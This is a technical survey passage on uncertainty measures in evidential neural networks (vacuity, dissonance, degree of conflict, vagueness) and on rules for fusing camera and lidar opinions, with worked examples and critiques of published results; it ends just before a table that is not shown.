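Vacuity and dissonance cannot both be close to 1, because their sum is at most 1. An average balance is never more than 1, so each class adds at most its own belief mass to the dissonance, and the total is at most 1 − u, where u is the vacuity. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) states this bound as a theorem. Both measures can still be moderate. For example, each is 0.5 when the evidence is (1.5, 1.5, 0). Another bound, useful when labels are scarce, links dissonance to the belief in wrong classes.

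The dissonance at a class boundary depends on the training loss. Suppose that half the images of a certain kind show pedestrians and half show cyclists, and that the network can't tell them apart. With the expected cross-entropy alone, the average loss is 1.50 for no evidence and 0.72 for evidence of (27, 27, 0), and it keeps falling as the network adds equal evidence for both classes. The best output then has a dissonance close to 1. With the KL penalty at full strength, (27, 27, 0) has a loss of 4.83, and the best balanced output has only about 0.6 units of evidence for each of the two classes. Its vacuity is 0.71 and its dissonance is 0.29, so a strong penalty makes overlap between classes look mostly like a lack of evidence.

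Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks* that the usual training encourages uncertainty where the network is likely to make errors, such as at class boundaries. It doesn't specifically encourage high vacuity for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

### Tests on unfamiliar inputs and class boundaries

Zhao and colleagues therefore added two terms to the loss. One rewards vacuity on a set of outliers, and the other rewards dissonance on training examples whose neighbours have different labels. They first tried this on three clusters of 1,000 points each in a plane, with 200 outliers in the bottom left and bottom right corners. Dissonance increased along the boundaries between the clusters. Vacuity rose across the whole bottom of the plane, but it did not rise as it should have at the top and sides,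 where the training set had no outliers. The network had learned where the training outliers were, rather than that all inputs far from the data are unfamiliar.

They then trained a network on five categories of CIFAR-10, used ships and trucks as outliers, and tested it on dogs, frogs and horses. The vacuity term raised the entropy of predictions for the new animals. The dissonance term made little difference on its own, but the network with both terms did best. This test used entropy for every method, so it does not show how well vacuity itself separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

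Nobody can hand-pick outliers to cover everything a vehicle's camera might capture, so Hu and colleagues used a generator, a second network that produces artificial images, to supply them. Its images look nothing like the real ones at the start of training and gradually become more similar. The classifier therefore trains on outliers at many distances from the real data, and it learns to give all of them high vacuity. Before this training, the evidential classifier gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of only about 0.2.

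The new network's vacuity separated familiar images (CIFAR-10) from unfamiliar ones (CIFAR-100) with an AUROC of 0.995. An ordinary evidential network, using entropy, scored 0.750. The new network scored 0.986 when it also used entropy, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on the generated images rather than from replacing entropy with vacuity. For dissonance, Hu and colleagues give only plots, in which the misclassified CIFAR-10 images had high dissonance and very low vacuity, as the theory predicts for images near a class boundary.

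In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues tested vacuity and dissonance on graphs, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations, where the task is to predict each paper's subject. They measured how well each score ranked wrong predictions above correct ones. Dissonance had an AUROC of 0.824 on Cora, 0.740 on Citeseer and 0.733 on Pubmed, compared with 0.706, 0.654 and 0.641 for vacuity. Dissonance also did better than the entropy of a plain softmax network, which scored 0.796, 0.714 and 0.685. This advantage is modest, but it did not require special training, since an ordinary evidential network already reached 0.815 on Cora with dissonance.

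Examples from unfamiliar classes were harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues left some classes out of training and measured how well each score identified examples from those classes. The table compares an ordinary evidential network with the full version of their method.

| Dataset | Vacuity, ordinary | Dissonance, ordinary | Vacuity, full method | Dissonance, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.876 | 0.755 |
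| Citeseer | 0.784 | 0.594 | 0.848 | 0.552 |
| Pubmed | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.634 | 0.781 | 0.934 | 0.764 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.532 | 0.701 | 0.823 | 0.766 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.882 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.876 |

With the full method, vacuity is a better score than dissonance on all six datasets. With the ordinary network, vacuity is worse than dissonance on both Amazon datasets and hardly better than chance on Amazon Computer.

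The full method gives the network a target for its evidence. Each labelled item contributes evidence for its own class to the items around it, and the contribution shrinks with the number of links between them. An item far from every labelled one therefore has a target with high vacuity. On Amazon Photo, removing this target lowered the AUROC of vacuity from 0.934 to 0.640. Vacuity worked well there because the target made it measure distance from the labelled data, and the unfamiliar classes did lie further away.

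These results support using dissonance as a sign of likely error, even after ordinary evidential training. Vacuity reliably indicates unfamiliar input only if the model is trained to give such input high vacuity. For a vehicle, this might mean adding lidar readings of heavy snow or of objects outside the known classes to the training data, and training the model to produce low evidence for every known class on those readings.

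### The degree of conflict between two opinions

Dissonance measures conflict within a single opinion, so it doesn't capture the disagreement between the camera and the lidar at the crossing. The camera's evidence is (27, 0, 0) and the lidar's is (0, 27, 0). Each favours only one class, so both have a dissonance of zero. Adding the evidence gives (27, 27, 0), which has a dissonance of 0.95. But two sensors that each had evidence for both classes could produce the same sum.

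The degree of conflict compares the opinions before they are combined. For two modalities with expected probabilities pₖ and qₖ and vacuities u₁ and u₂, it is

conflict = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ| × (1 − u₁)(1 − u₂)

The half-sum is the distance between the two predictions, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The other factors are the certainties of the two modalities. At the crossing, the probabilities are (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) and (0.033, 0.933, 0.033), which differ by 0.9 for both pedestrian and cyclist. The half-sum is 0.9, the product of the certainties is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the degree of conflict is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

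Certainty has a strong effect because it enters the formula twice, once as a factor and once by limiting how far the expected probabilities can move from one third. If two modalities' opinions have the same certainty c and give all their belief to different classes, the degree of conflict is c³, which is only 0.125 at a certainty of 0.5.

The table applies the three measures to several situations at the crossing.

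| Situation | Camera evidence | Lidar evidence | Vacuities | Dissonances | Degree of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick fog | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 27, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0 | 0.73 |
| Weak lidar return | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.75 | 0, 0 | 0.15 |
| Both find it ambiguous | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
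| Only the lidar finds it ambiguous | 27, 0, 0 | 13.5, 13.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 | 0.36 |

Fog, confident disagreement and a person pushing a bicycle now give three different patterns, which the averaged softmax probabilities could not.

The degree of conflict can be low even when the inputs are mismatched. In the row with the weak lidar return, the lidar may well have picked up a cyclist behind the pedestrian. The inputs would then be mismatched, but the degree of conflict is only 0.15 because the lidar network produced little evidence. If it had produced none, the degree of conflict would be zero whatever the lidar was pointing at. This suits a system that uses the degree of conflict to decide how much to discount a modality, since a weak opinion has little influence anyway, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to find misaligned cases in a dataset.

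Any error in the vacuity also carries through the formula, so a network that outputs too much evidence for an unfamiliar object can raise the degree of conflict.

Dempster's rule measures conflict as the sum of the products of the two modalities' belief masses for different classes. For the confident disagreement, this sum is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the degree of conflict. But when both sensors assign a belief mass of 0.45 to each of two classes, the sum is 2 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.405, although their opinions are identical. Dempster's measure therefore mixes disagreement between modalities with ambiguity within each one.

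### Vagueness: belief in a group of classes

The last row of the table shows a case that the degree of conflict handles badly. The lidar evidence rules out a car but does not distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist. This is compatible with the camera's confident prediction of "pedestrian", yet the degree of conflict is 0.36. The problem originates in the lidar's opinion, which can only represent "pedestrian or cyclist" by assigning a belief of 0.45 to each.

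Assigning the 0.9 to the set {pedestrian, cyclist} as a whole would be more faithful, but the simplified opinions used by most evidential classifiers do not allow this. In subjective logic, this kind of belief is called vagueness. A vague modality has evidence for a group of classes but none that distinguishes between them, whereas a dissonant modality has evidence for each class individually.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues found the problem in a network that classifies rooms (*Hyper-Opinion Vagueness Quantification for Robust Multimodal Learning*, AAAI 2026). Dining rooms and living rooms both contain tables and chairs, so Xu and colleagues' method could rule out a bathroom but could not distinguish between the other two. Hu, Jiang and colleagues instead use a hyper-opinion, which can assign belief to chosen groups of classes as well as to single classes. To choose the groups, they average the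 network's features for each class and group two classes when the cosine similarity of their averages is above 0.5.

With K classes and σ groups, the belief in any class or group is its evidence divided by T, where T is the total evidence plus K + σ. The vacuity is (K + σ)/T, and the vagueness is the total belief in groups. Suppose there are four classes of room in two groups, {dining, living} and {bathroom, kitchen}. A picture yields 1 unit of evidence for dining room, 1 for living room and 12 for the group that contains both. Then T = 14 + 6 = 20, the beliefs in dining room and living room are 0.05 each, the vagueness is 0.6 and the vacuity is 0.3.

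Before fusion, the method divides the belief in each group equally among its members. The dining room and the living room then each have a belief of 0.05 + 0.3 = 0.35, which gives an ordinary opinion with a dissonance of 0.7. The groups help each network learn, but the fusion rule does not use them. The method also makes smaller training updates for a modality whose output is uncertain.

Hu and colleagues tested accuracy with half of the modalities corrupted. On the room images of NYU Depth V2 under the strongest Gaussian noise, their method reached 57.4 per cent, compared with 54.6 for Xu and colleagues' method and 56.2 for the best competitor. On CREMA-D, which contains recordings of emotional speech, the three methods reached 63.9, 50.0 and 54.6 per cent respectively. Adding only the smaller updates to Xu and colleagues' method raised its accuracy by about one point, so not all of the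 gain comes from the groups. But on another set of room images, accuracy increased with the number of groups, which suggests that they contribute.

The paper also plots vagueness against accuracy on a set of video clips with sound. As training went on, vagueness fell and accuracy rose, and vagueness stayed higher when the training set was smaller. Hu and colleagues interpret this as an inverse relation between vagueness and performance. But many quantities fall during training. Vagueness also shrinks with more data, so it may partly reflect a lack of training examples, and high vagueness need not mean that the sound or the picture lacks the information to separate the classes.

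### Keeping the groups during fusion

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-view Random-set Learning*, object that dividing the groups before fusion discards information that another modality could use. In their example, a text is compatible with "neutral" and "fear", and a picture with "surprise" and "fear". The correct label is "fear", the only class in both groups. Their method represents each prediction as a random set (a distribution of belief over sets of classes), keeps the groups, and intersects them during fusion.

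Even ten classes form 1,023 non-empty sets, so the method keeps only pairs of classes that overlap in a given modality. To measure the overlap, it connects training examples of the two classes that lie in each other's neighbourhood. Each class has a total weight of one, spread equally over its examples, and the overlap is the largest total weight that can be matched along these connections. It ranges from 0 for separate classes to 1 for thoroughly mixed ones. The camera and the lidar can have different pairs, because classes that look alike in a photograph may differ in depth.

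Each network then outputs belief masses for the single classes and the selected pairs. Fusion multiplies each mass from one modality by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the intersection of the two sets. It discards products whose intersection is empty and rescales the rest to add up to one. Finally, the method splits any mass still assigned to a pair equally between its two classes.

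To test whether the pairs capture real ambiguity, Zuo and colleagues made 1,200 artificial cases with three classes. One modality could not separate the second class from the third, and the other could not separate the first from the second. The belief in groups identified the ambiguous cases with an AUROC of 0.988, compared with 0.952 for the hyper-opinion method. This tests vagueness more directly than its decline during training does, because the correct answer was known for every case. Accuracy was 95.2 per cent, compared with 90.1 per cent for hyper-opinions, and all of the improvement was in the second class, which is ambiguous in both modalities.

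The method was also the most accurate on all eight real datasets, averaging 90.9 per cent against 86.2 for the best competitor. Hyper-opinions had mixed results in the same tests. They were more accurate than Han and colleagues' original method on a set of scene images (72.4 per cent against 66.4), but less accurate on leaves from 100 plant species (73.5 against 87.6).

Assigning belief to pairs of classes explains little of Zuo and colleagues' lead. When they allowed only single classes, average accuracy on four of the datasets fell from 92.4 to 92.2 per cent, and the largest drop on any one dataset was 0.5 points. Averaging the masses instead of intersecting the sets lowered average accuracy to 91.0 per cent.

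A small calculation suggests why the pairs matter so little for accuracy. If all the belief from the text is on {neutral, fear} and all the belief from the picture is on {surprise, fear}, the fused belief is entirely on "fear", with no conflict. If each modality's belief is instead split equally between its two classes, the product for "fear" with "fear" is 0.25, and the other three combinations are contradictory. The rule discards these and rescales, so "fear" again has all the belief. The prediction is the same, but 0.75 now counts as conflict, even though the two modalities were compatible. Keeping the pairs may therefore be more useful for measuring conflict than for improving accuracy, and the experiments mostly measured accuracy.

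With more than two classes, however, the method's output has no mass for the set of all classes, and therefore no vacuity. For a lidar in fog, the method would have to divide all the belief among single classes and pairs of classes, much as softmax divides probability among classes.

### Wrongly paired images and captions

Some collections of images and captions contain mismatched pairs, like the food review in which the text is about a sauce and the picture shows a burger. This problem, called noisy correspondence, harms cross-modal retrieval, which is finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. *Deep Evidential Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (Qin et al., 2022) applies evidential learning to the problem.

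Retrieval has no fixed list of classes, so evidence must be defined differently. *Brain-Inspired Capture* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes evidential methods for retrieval as treating the task as classification in both directions. The candidate captions are the classes for a given photograph, and the candidate photographs are the classes for a given caption. Some methods then use the evidence from both directions to detect mismatched pairs.

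The measures from the crossing also apply to matching photographs with captions, with some changes. If the burger photograph matches none of the captions, a good network should output high vacuity. If it matches a caption that belongs to a different photograph, vacuity is low and the belief goes to the wrong candidate. If two captions describe a burger, dissonance is high even though the original pair may be correct. A system that rejects every pair with a low belief mass would therefore discard good data. Vacuity also depends on the number of classes, which here is the number of captions. With 128 captions, a vacuity of 0.2 requires 512 units of evidence.

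Training is difficult because the pairs serve as labels. For the burger photograph, the loss rewards evidence for the caption about the sauce, so the network has to learn from the same errors it is supposed to detect.

Shao and colleagues' system uses recordings of brain activity to retrieve the image a person is looking at. It uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images and text, to encode four altered copies of each candidate image, such as a blurred one and a noisy one. A small network gives each copy a single amount of evidence, e, which determines its uncertainty, 1/(e + 1), and its weight, e/(e + 1). The complete system achieved relative improvements of 9.2 and 8.0 per cent over earlier results on two benchmarks.

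The evidence here measures the quality of each copy, not whether an image and a recording belong together. Each copy has only one number, so there are no competing classes and no dissonance. Shao and colleagues write that a lack of evidence makes the weight vanish, but they calculate the evidence as exp(softplus(x)), which equals 1 + eˣ and is always greater than one. The weight of a copy therefore never falls below one half, and no copy can count for more than twice as much as another in the evidence-weighted average.

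## Choosing a rule for combining modalities

The choice of fusion rule determines what happens to the camera's 27 units of evidence for a pedestrian when the lidar agrees, disagrees or detects nothing. Papers usually write fusion rules in terms of belief masses, but the three most common ones are easier to compare as operations on evidence. If two modalities give a class e₁ and e₂ units of evidence, the fused evidence for that class is:

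- Dempster's rule: e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/K
- cumulative fusion: e₁ + e₂
- averaging: (e₁ + e₂)/2

Han and colleagues used Dempster's rule and described the sets of masses it combines as independent. In 2022, *Trusted Multi-View Deep Learning with Opinion Aggregation* (Liu, Yue and colleagues) replaced it with cumulative fusion, which also suits independent sources because each one contributes new evidence. Xu and colleagues chose averaging, which they described as a rule for dependent opinions. If a second modality only repeats the first, adding its evidence would count the same information twice.

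### Why Dempster's rule never raises vacuity

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass in one opinion by each mass in the other. If both masses belong to the same class, the product goes to that class. The product of a class's belief mass and the other opinion's vacuity also goes to that class, and the product of the two vacuities remains vacuity. Products of beliefs in different classes are contradictory, so the rule discards them and rescales the rest. If C is the discarded total, the fused opinion is

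b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(1 − C)

u = u₁u₂/(1 − C)

Evidence equals K times belief divided by vacuity. The factor 1 − C cancels in this ratio, leaving K(b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁u₂). Since b/u equals e/K in each opinion, this simplifies to e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂/K. The fused evidence for a class therefore depends only on the two modalities' evidence for that class, and the amount of conflict has no separate effect.

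None of the three terms can be negative, so each class ends up with at least as much evidence as either modality gave it. Vacuity is K divided by the sum of K and the total evidence, so it falls unless the other modality has no evidence, in which case it stays the same. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* proves the same result from the masses. For these simplified opinions, Dempster's rule always produces at least as much evidence as the sum Liu and colleagues use, so they are mistaken to criticise it for not guaranteeing this decrease.

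The table gives the fused vacuity in three situations at the crossing.

| Situation | Camera evidence | Lidar evidence | Dempster's rule | Cumulative fusion | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 27, 0 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Both indicate a pedestrian | 27, 0, 0 | 27, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| Lidar silent | 27, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |

The camera's own vacuity is 0.1. With Dempster's rule or cumulative fusion, adding a lidar that flatly contradicts the camera lowers the vacuity to 0.053. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* lists higher fused vacuity under conflict as an advantage of Dempster's rule, but it is higher only than the 0.01 that the rule gives when the two sensors agree.

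Averaging leaves the vacuity at 0.1 whether the sensors agree or conflict, but the dissonance (uncertainty from similar belief in competing classes) does change. When the sensors agree, the averaged evidence is (27, 0, 0) and the dissonance is 0. When they conflict, the averaged evidence is (13.5, 13.5, 0) and the dissonance is 0.9.

When the lidar provides no evidence, Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion leave the camera's opinion unchanged, which seems right for a sensor that has failed. Averaging halves the camera's evidence. If nine sensors beside the camera provided no evidence, averaging all ten would leave 2.7 units of evidence and a vacuity of 0.53.

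This tolerance of silent sensors helps explain the early success of Dempster's rule. Han and colleagues added noise to half the modalities in six datasets, and their method kept more of its accuracy than methods that joined all the features into one input. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* also proves a limit on how much a second opinion can reduce the belief in the correct class. The limit approaches zero as the second opinion's vacuity approaches one, so it protects well against a noisy sensor but little against a confident mistake. If the object is a pedestrian, the confidently wrong lidar reduces the belief in "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.47.

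Liu and colleagues treated lower vacuity as a goal, writing that a good aggregation method should reduce overall uncertainty. To test this, they added noise to half of the test cases on six datasets and compared the fused vacuity with that of the best single modality. On CUB, which pairs bird photographs with text descriptions, fusion lowered the average from 0.49 to 0.23, and it also lowered the average on the other five datasets. But adding evidence can only lower vacuity, so the averages would have fallen even if every modality had contradicted the others.

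They also proved cumulative fusion reduces the prediction error. The proof assumes the other modalities have evidence only for the correct class, which excludes conflict. At the crossing, when the camera is right and the lidar is confidently wrong, the squared error of the expected probabilities rises from 0.007 for the camera alone to 0.50 after fusion.

### Whether the modalities are independent

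Here, two modalities are independent if their errors are unrelated once the true class is known. A camera and a lidar partly meet this condition. Darkness hardly affects the lidar, and mud on the camera's lens doesn't affect it at all. But a parked van can hide a bicycle's wheels from both sensors, and distant objects are hard to recognise with either. If the two networks learned from the same labels, an annotator's mistakes can affect both.

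Suppose both sensors have weaker evidence of (18, 9, 0), so each alone gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.63. Dempster's rule raises this to 0.76, cumulative fusion gives 0.65, and averaging leaves it at 0.63. If the sensors lean towards "pedestrian" for separate reasons, their agreement is informative and should raise the probability. If both do so because a van hides the wheels, the second sensor adds no information and averaging gives the better answer.

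Dependence between modalities causes larger errors as the number of modalities grows. Under Dempster's rule, the fused value of 1 + e/K for each class is the product of the modalities' values. If six modalities each have 27 units of evidence for "pedestrian" and K is 3, the product is 10⁶ and the fused vacuity is one in a million. Cumulative fusion gives a vacuity of 0.018, and averaging gives 0.1. If the six inputs were copies of one photograph, only the average would be correct.

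Common benchmarks are close to this situation. In five of the six datasets that Han and colleagues used, the "views" are different descriptions of the same picture or video. For Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, they are the outputs of two image networks given the same photograph. Such views can still complement each other. On PIE, a set of face images with three kinds of features, removing any one kind lowered the accuracy of Han and colleagues' method from 92.0 per cent to between 84.1 and 89.6. Even so, the errors from different views may be strongly related.

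Gao and colleagues write that Dempster–Shafer fusion assumes consistent modalities and overlooks complementary ones, but this is only partly true at the level of opinions. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, in that order. The camera rules out a car, with evidence (13.5, 13.5, 0), and the lidar rules out a cyclist, with evidence (13.5, 0, 13.5). Dempster's rule gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.75, because the product term raises the probability of the only class that both sensors support. Cumulative fusion gives 0.49 and averaging gives 0.48.

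A rule that combines finished opinions cannot recover a pattern that appears only when the raw features are combined. *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* addresses this with a pseudo modality, an additional input that joins the features of all the others. Adding the pseudo modality raised accuracy from 67.7 to 71.6 per cent on Scene15, a set of scene photographs, and from 65.3 to 69.4 per cent on HMDB, a set of videos of human actions. But the pseudo modality only repeats the other modalities' features, and Dempster's rule counts its evidence as if it came from a new source. The gain in accuracy is real, but at least part of the accompanying fall in vacuity comes from counting the same data twice.

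### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule in 1979. His example involved medical diagnoses, and *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to two modalities. Suppose that, at the crossing, the camera assigns a belief of 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "car", while the lidar assigns 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "car". Neither has any vacuity. The rule multiplies the two beliefs in "car" to get 0.0001 and discards the other 0.9999 as conflict. Rescaling then raises the belief in "car" to 1, although each sensor assigned it only 0.01.

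*An introduction to DSmT* (2009), which presents a rival theory of combining evidence, points out that any positive belief in "car", however small, becomes certainty. Cumulative fusion and averaging avoid this result. Both give beliefs of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, but they also leave the vacuity at zero.

One can defend the result as a process of elimination. An opinion with no vacuity and no belief in "cyclist" rules out a cyclist. If the camera rules out a cyclist and the lidar rules out a pedestrian, only a car remains. On this view, the problem is the inputs, because no real sensor can justify such certainty.

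Rolf Haenni similarly argued that the example is misleading. *DSmT*, another paper on the rival theory, objects that he solved a modified example and left the original unsolved. Others recommend checking the degree of conflict or discounting the sources before combining them. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can help, but argues that no theory determines in advance when the rule's result can be trusted, and that the problem returns whenever conflict remains high after discounting.

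Another option is to use a different rule, such as Ronald Yager's, which assigns the discarded mass to the set of all classes instead of rescaling the remaining mass. In a version of the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, *DSmT* reports that Yager's rule gives 0.01 to the unlikely class and the other 0.99 to the whole set, as vacuity.

Zadeh also conjectured that some bodies of evidence cannot be combined. In *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Yen (2013) argues that this conjecture depends on how Zadeh modelled the masses. Yen proposes a different model, based on conditional distributions, in which the conjecture does not restrict the use of Dempster's rule.

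The example is less damaging for an evidential network because finite evidence always leaves some vacuity. With evidence of (294, 0, 3) from the camera and (0, 294, 3) from the lidar, each opinion has a vacuity of 0.01. Dempster's rule then produces (294, 294, 9), and the belief in "car" is only 0.015. But the vacuity falls to 0.005, which is still a problem because the two opinions almost completely contradict each other.

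The original result returns if the evidence is large enough. With (29,700, 0, 300) and (0, 29,700, 300), the fused evidence is 30,600 for "car" and 29,700 for each of the others. A network with an exponential activation produces evidence of 29,700 at a raw score of about 10.3. Bezirganyan and colleagues use such an activation and cap it only at 10¹³. A designer who combines it with Dempster's rule should therefore check how much evidence the networks produce.

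Researchers still use the rule despite Zadeh's example. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025), for instance, combines its opinions the same way Han and colleagues do.

### The colour-blind observer

Xu and colleagues objected to any rule that lowers the vacuity whenever it adds a modality. In their example, two observers watch somebody draw black, white, red and green balls from a box. Observer A has normal vision, while observer B cannot distinguish red from green. When a red ball appears, A reports red and B may report green. Nobody knows in advance that B is colour-blind, so both opinions count as equally reliable. Xu and colleagues argue that combining them should not automatically reduce the uncertainty.

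Their fusion rule weights each belief by the other modality's vacuity, so that the more certain modality has more influence:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂)

Their first proposition is that this is equivalent to averaging the evidence. The second is that adding an opinion lowers the vacuity if the new opinion has less vacuity than the original, and raises it if the new opinion has more.

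Suppose that each observer has 36 units of evidence for the colour they report, which gives a vacuity of 0.1. After a red ball, cumulative fusion lowers the vacuity to 0.053, while averaging keeps it at 0.1 and so avoids the unjustified gain in confidence. But the averaged vacuity is also 0.1 after a white ball, which both observers identify correctly, so nobody could tell from the averaged vacuity alone that the red ball was the doubtful case.

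The example also involves the vagueness discussed earlier, since B's most accurate report would be "red or green", which does not conflict with A's.

### Whether vacuity rises under conflict

Xu and colleagues claim more than the example requires. They say they prove that uncertainty increases for conflicting cases, and that the fused reliability (one minus the vacuity) is then lower than that of each modality. Their second proposition does not support this, because it compares only the two vacuities and includes neither the classes that the opinions favour nor the degree of conflict.

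With averaging, the fused vacuity is the harmonic mean of the two input vacuities, so it always lies between them. When the confident camera and the confident lidar contradict each other, each with a vacuity of 0.1, the fused vacuity is still 0.1.

The experiment on uncertainty has a similar gap, since its plot includes no mismatched modalities. Xu and colleagues added noise of four strengths to half of the CUB test cases and plotted the vacuity of the noisy and the normal cases. The two curves almost coincided when the noise was weak, but the noisy cases had higher vacuity when it was stronger. The second proposition predicts this higher vacuity, because a noisy modality yields little evidence.

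They did use mismatched modalities in another plot, which covers HandWritten, a dataset of digits with six kinds of features. Replacing the content of one modality clearly raised its degree of conflict with the others. Their conflict measure therefore detects misalignment, even though their fused vacuity may not.

To test vacuity directly, Bezirganyan and colleagues replaced one modality in each test case with a reading from a different class and measured how well the fused vacuity separated these cases from normal ones. When the modalities were combined by averaging, the AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.54 on five datasets, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising because the replacement is a clean reading of another case and likely provides about as much evidence as the original. On PIE, the conflicting cases tended to have lower vacuity than the normal ones.

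Cumulative fusion performed no better, with scores between 0.35 and 0.56. Dempster's rule reached 0.72 on Caltech101 and 0.61 on HandWritten, but it was close to chance on CUB and Scene15 and scored only 0.36 on PIE. The two better results are consistent with the table for the crossing, where only Dempster's rule gives different vacuities for agreement and conflict, even though it is the rule that critics most often accuse of ignoring conflict.

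These scores do not measure how well the dissonance of the fused opinion would detect conflict. Dissonance should detect conflict better than vacuity does when both modalities are confident, but averaging evidence, like summing it, does not distinguish contradiction between the sensors from ambiguity in both. Bezirganyan and colleagues' own method measures the degree of conflict before fusion and uses it to discount the modalities.

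### A loss that penalises conflict

To reduce the conflict that arises when a network misreads an aligned case, Xu and colleagues train on aligned cases and add the degree of conflict to the loss. The full loss is

loss = fused loss + β × (sum of the modality losses) + γ × conflict loss

The fused loss and the modality losses each consist of the expected cross-entropy plus the KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes. The conflict loss is the sum of each modality's degree of conflict with every other modality, divided by the number of modalities minus one. With two modalities, this is twice their degree of conflict, so it is 1.46 for the confident disagreement at the crossing.

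Liu and colleagues had already used a similar term, which subtracts the average entropy of two predictions from the entropy of their average. It is zero for identical predictions and about 0.76 for the confident disagreement. It compares only the expected probabilities, whereas Xu and colleagues' term also multiplies by the certainty of both opinions, so their term has less effect on a modality with little evidence.

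Both terms reward agreement regardless of the label. Suppose that a vehicle also has a radar, and that the camera correctly indicates a pedestrian while the lidar and radar both confidently indicate a cyclist. Xu and colleagues' conflict loss is 1.46, from the camera's disagreement with each of the other two. Changing the camera network's output to "cyclist" would reduce the loss to zero, but correcting only the lidar network's output would leave it at 1.46, because the radar would then disagree with the other two. The loss therefore pushes the camera network towards the wrong class.

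The other losses counteract this effect because, unlike the conflict loss, they use the label. With only the camera and lidar, and with β and γ equal to one, reducing the camera's evidence for the correct class from 27 to 10 lowers the conflict loss by 0.27. But it raises the camera's own loss by 0.10 and the fused loss by 0.59, so the total loss increases. A large γ could make the same change reduce the total loss.

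The objection is stronger when the training set contains undetected mismatches, because the conflict loss then trains two networks to make matching predictions for different objects, even if each network's prediction is correct for its own input. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all training cases are aligned, which may be hard to guarantee for data from real vehicles. Even in aligned data, one modality may contain information that another lacks, and a strong penalty could keep the network for the better modality from using it.

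### Accuracy on six datasets

Xu and colleagues compared their method with five others on six datasets. For the conflicting tests, they added noise to some cases and replaced a random modality in others with one from a different class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three evidential methods. Each column is named after the method's fusion rule, but the methods also differ in their training losses.

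| Dataset | Modalities | Averaging, aligned | Cumulative, aligned | Dempster, aligned | Averaging, conflicting | Cumulative, conflicting | Dempster, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HandWritten | 6 | 99.40 | 99.25 | 98.51 | 94.40 | 93.05 | 92.76 |
| CUB | 2 | 98.50 | 95.43 | 90.57 | 76.50 | 74.43 | 73.37 |
| HMDB | 2 | 90.84 | 88.20 | 65.17 | 70.84 | 67.62 | 47.17 |
| Scene15 | 3 | 76.19 | 75.57 | 67.71 | 56.97 | 48.42 | 42.27 |
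| Caltech101 | 2 | 95.36 | 94.63 | 92.80 | 92.36 | 90.63 | 90.16 |
| PIE | 3 | 94.71 | 92.33 | 91.85 | 84.00 | 68.16 | 61.65 |

Xu and colleagues' method had the highest accuracy in every test. Its largest lead was on the conflicting version of PIE, where it scored 84.00 per cent and the next best method scored 68.16. Xu and colleagues report this 15.8-point difference as a relative improvement of 23.24 per cent. They attribute the results on aligned data to the conflict loss and those on conflicting data to the fusion rule.

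The second explanation is doubtful. An average is a sum divided by a constant, so with the same networks and equal weights, cumulative fusion and averaging rank the classes in the same order and make the same prediction. They can differ in accuracy only if the networks differ or if the averaging gives the modalities unequal weights, which can happen when there are more than two. The lead over Liu and colleagues' method on PIE must therefore come from the training or the weights.

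### Order dependence

Xu and colleagues define averaging for two opinions and write the fusion of more than two modalities as a chain of these averages. Bezirganyan and colleagues point out that the result depends on the order in which the modalities are combined. Suppose three modalities have 3, 5 and 10 units of evidence for a class. Averaging the first two gives 4, and averaging this with 10 gives 7. In the reverse order, averaging 10 and 5 gives 7.5, and averaging this with 3 gives 5.25.

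Each new step halves the weight of all the earlier modalities. With six modalities, as in HandWritten, the last has a weight of 1/2 and the first two have 1/32 each. The last modality therefore counts sixteen times as much as the first, only because of its position in the list. Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion do not have this problem, because products and sums do not depend on order.

The repair is to add the evidence from all the modalities and divide once by their number. In the example, this gives 6 whatever the order of the modalities. The fused vacuity is then the harmonic mean of the individual vacuities, so it is no more sensitive to conflict than before.

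Bezirganyan and colleagues compared the rules on tests in which every case had one replaced modality. The table gives the accuracies in per cent.

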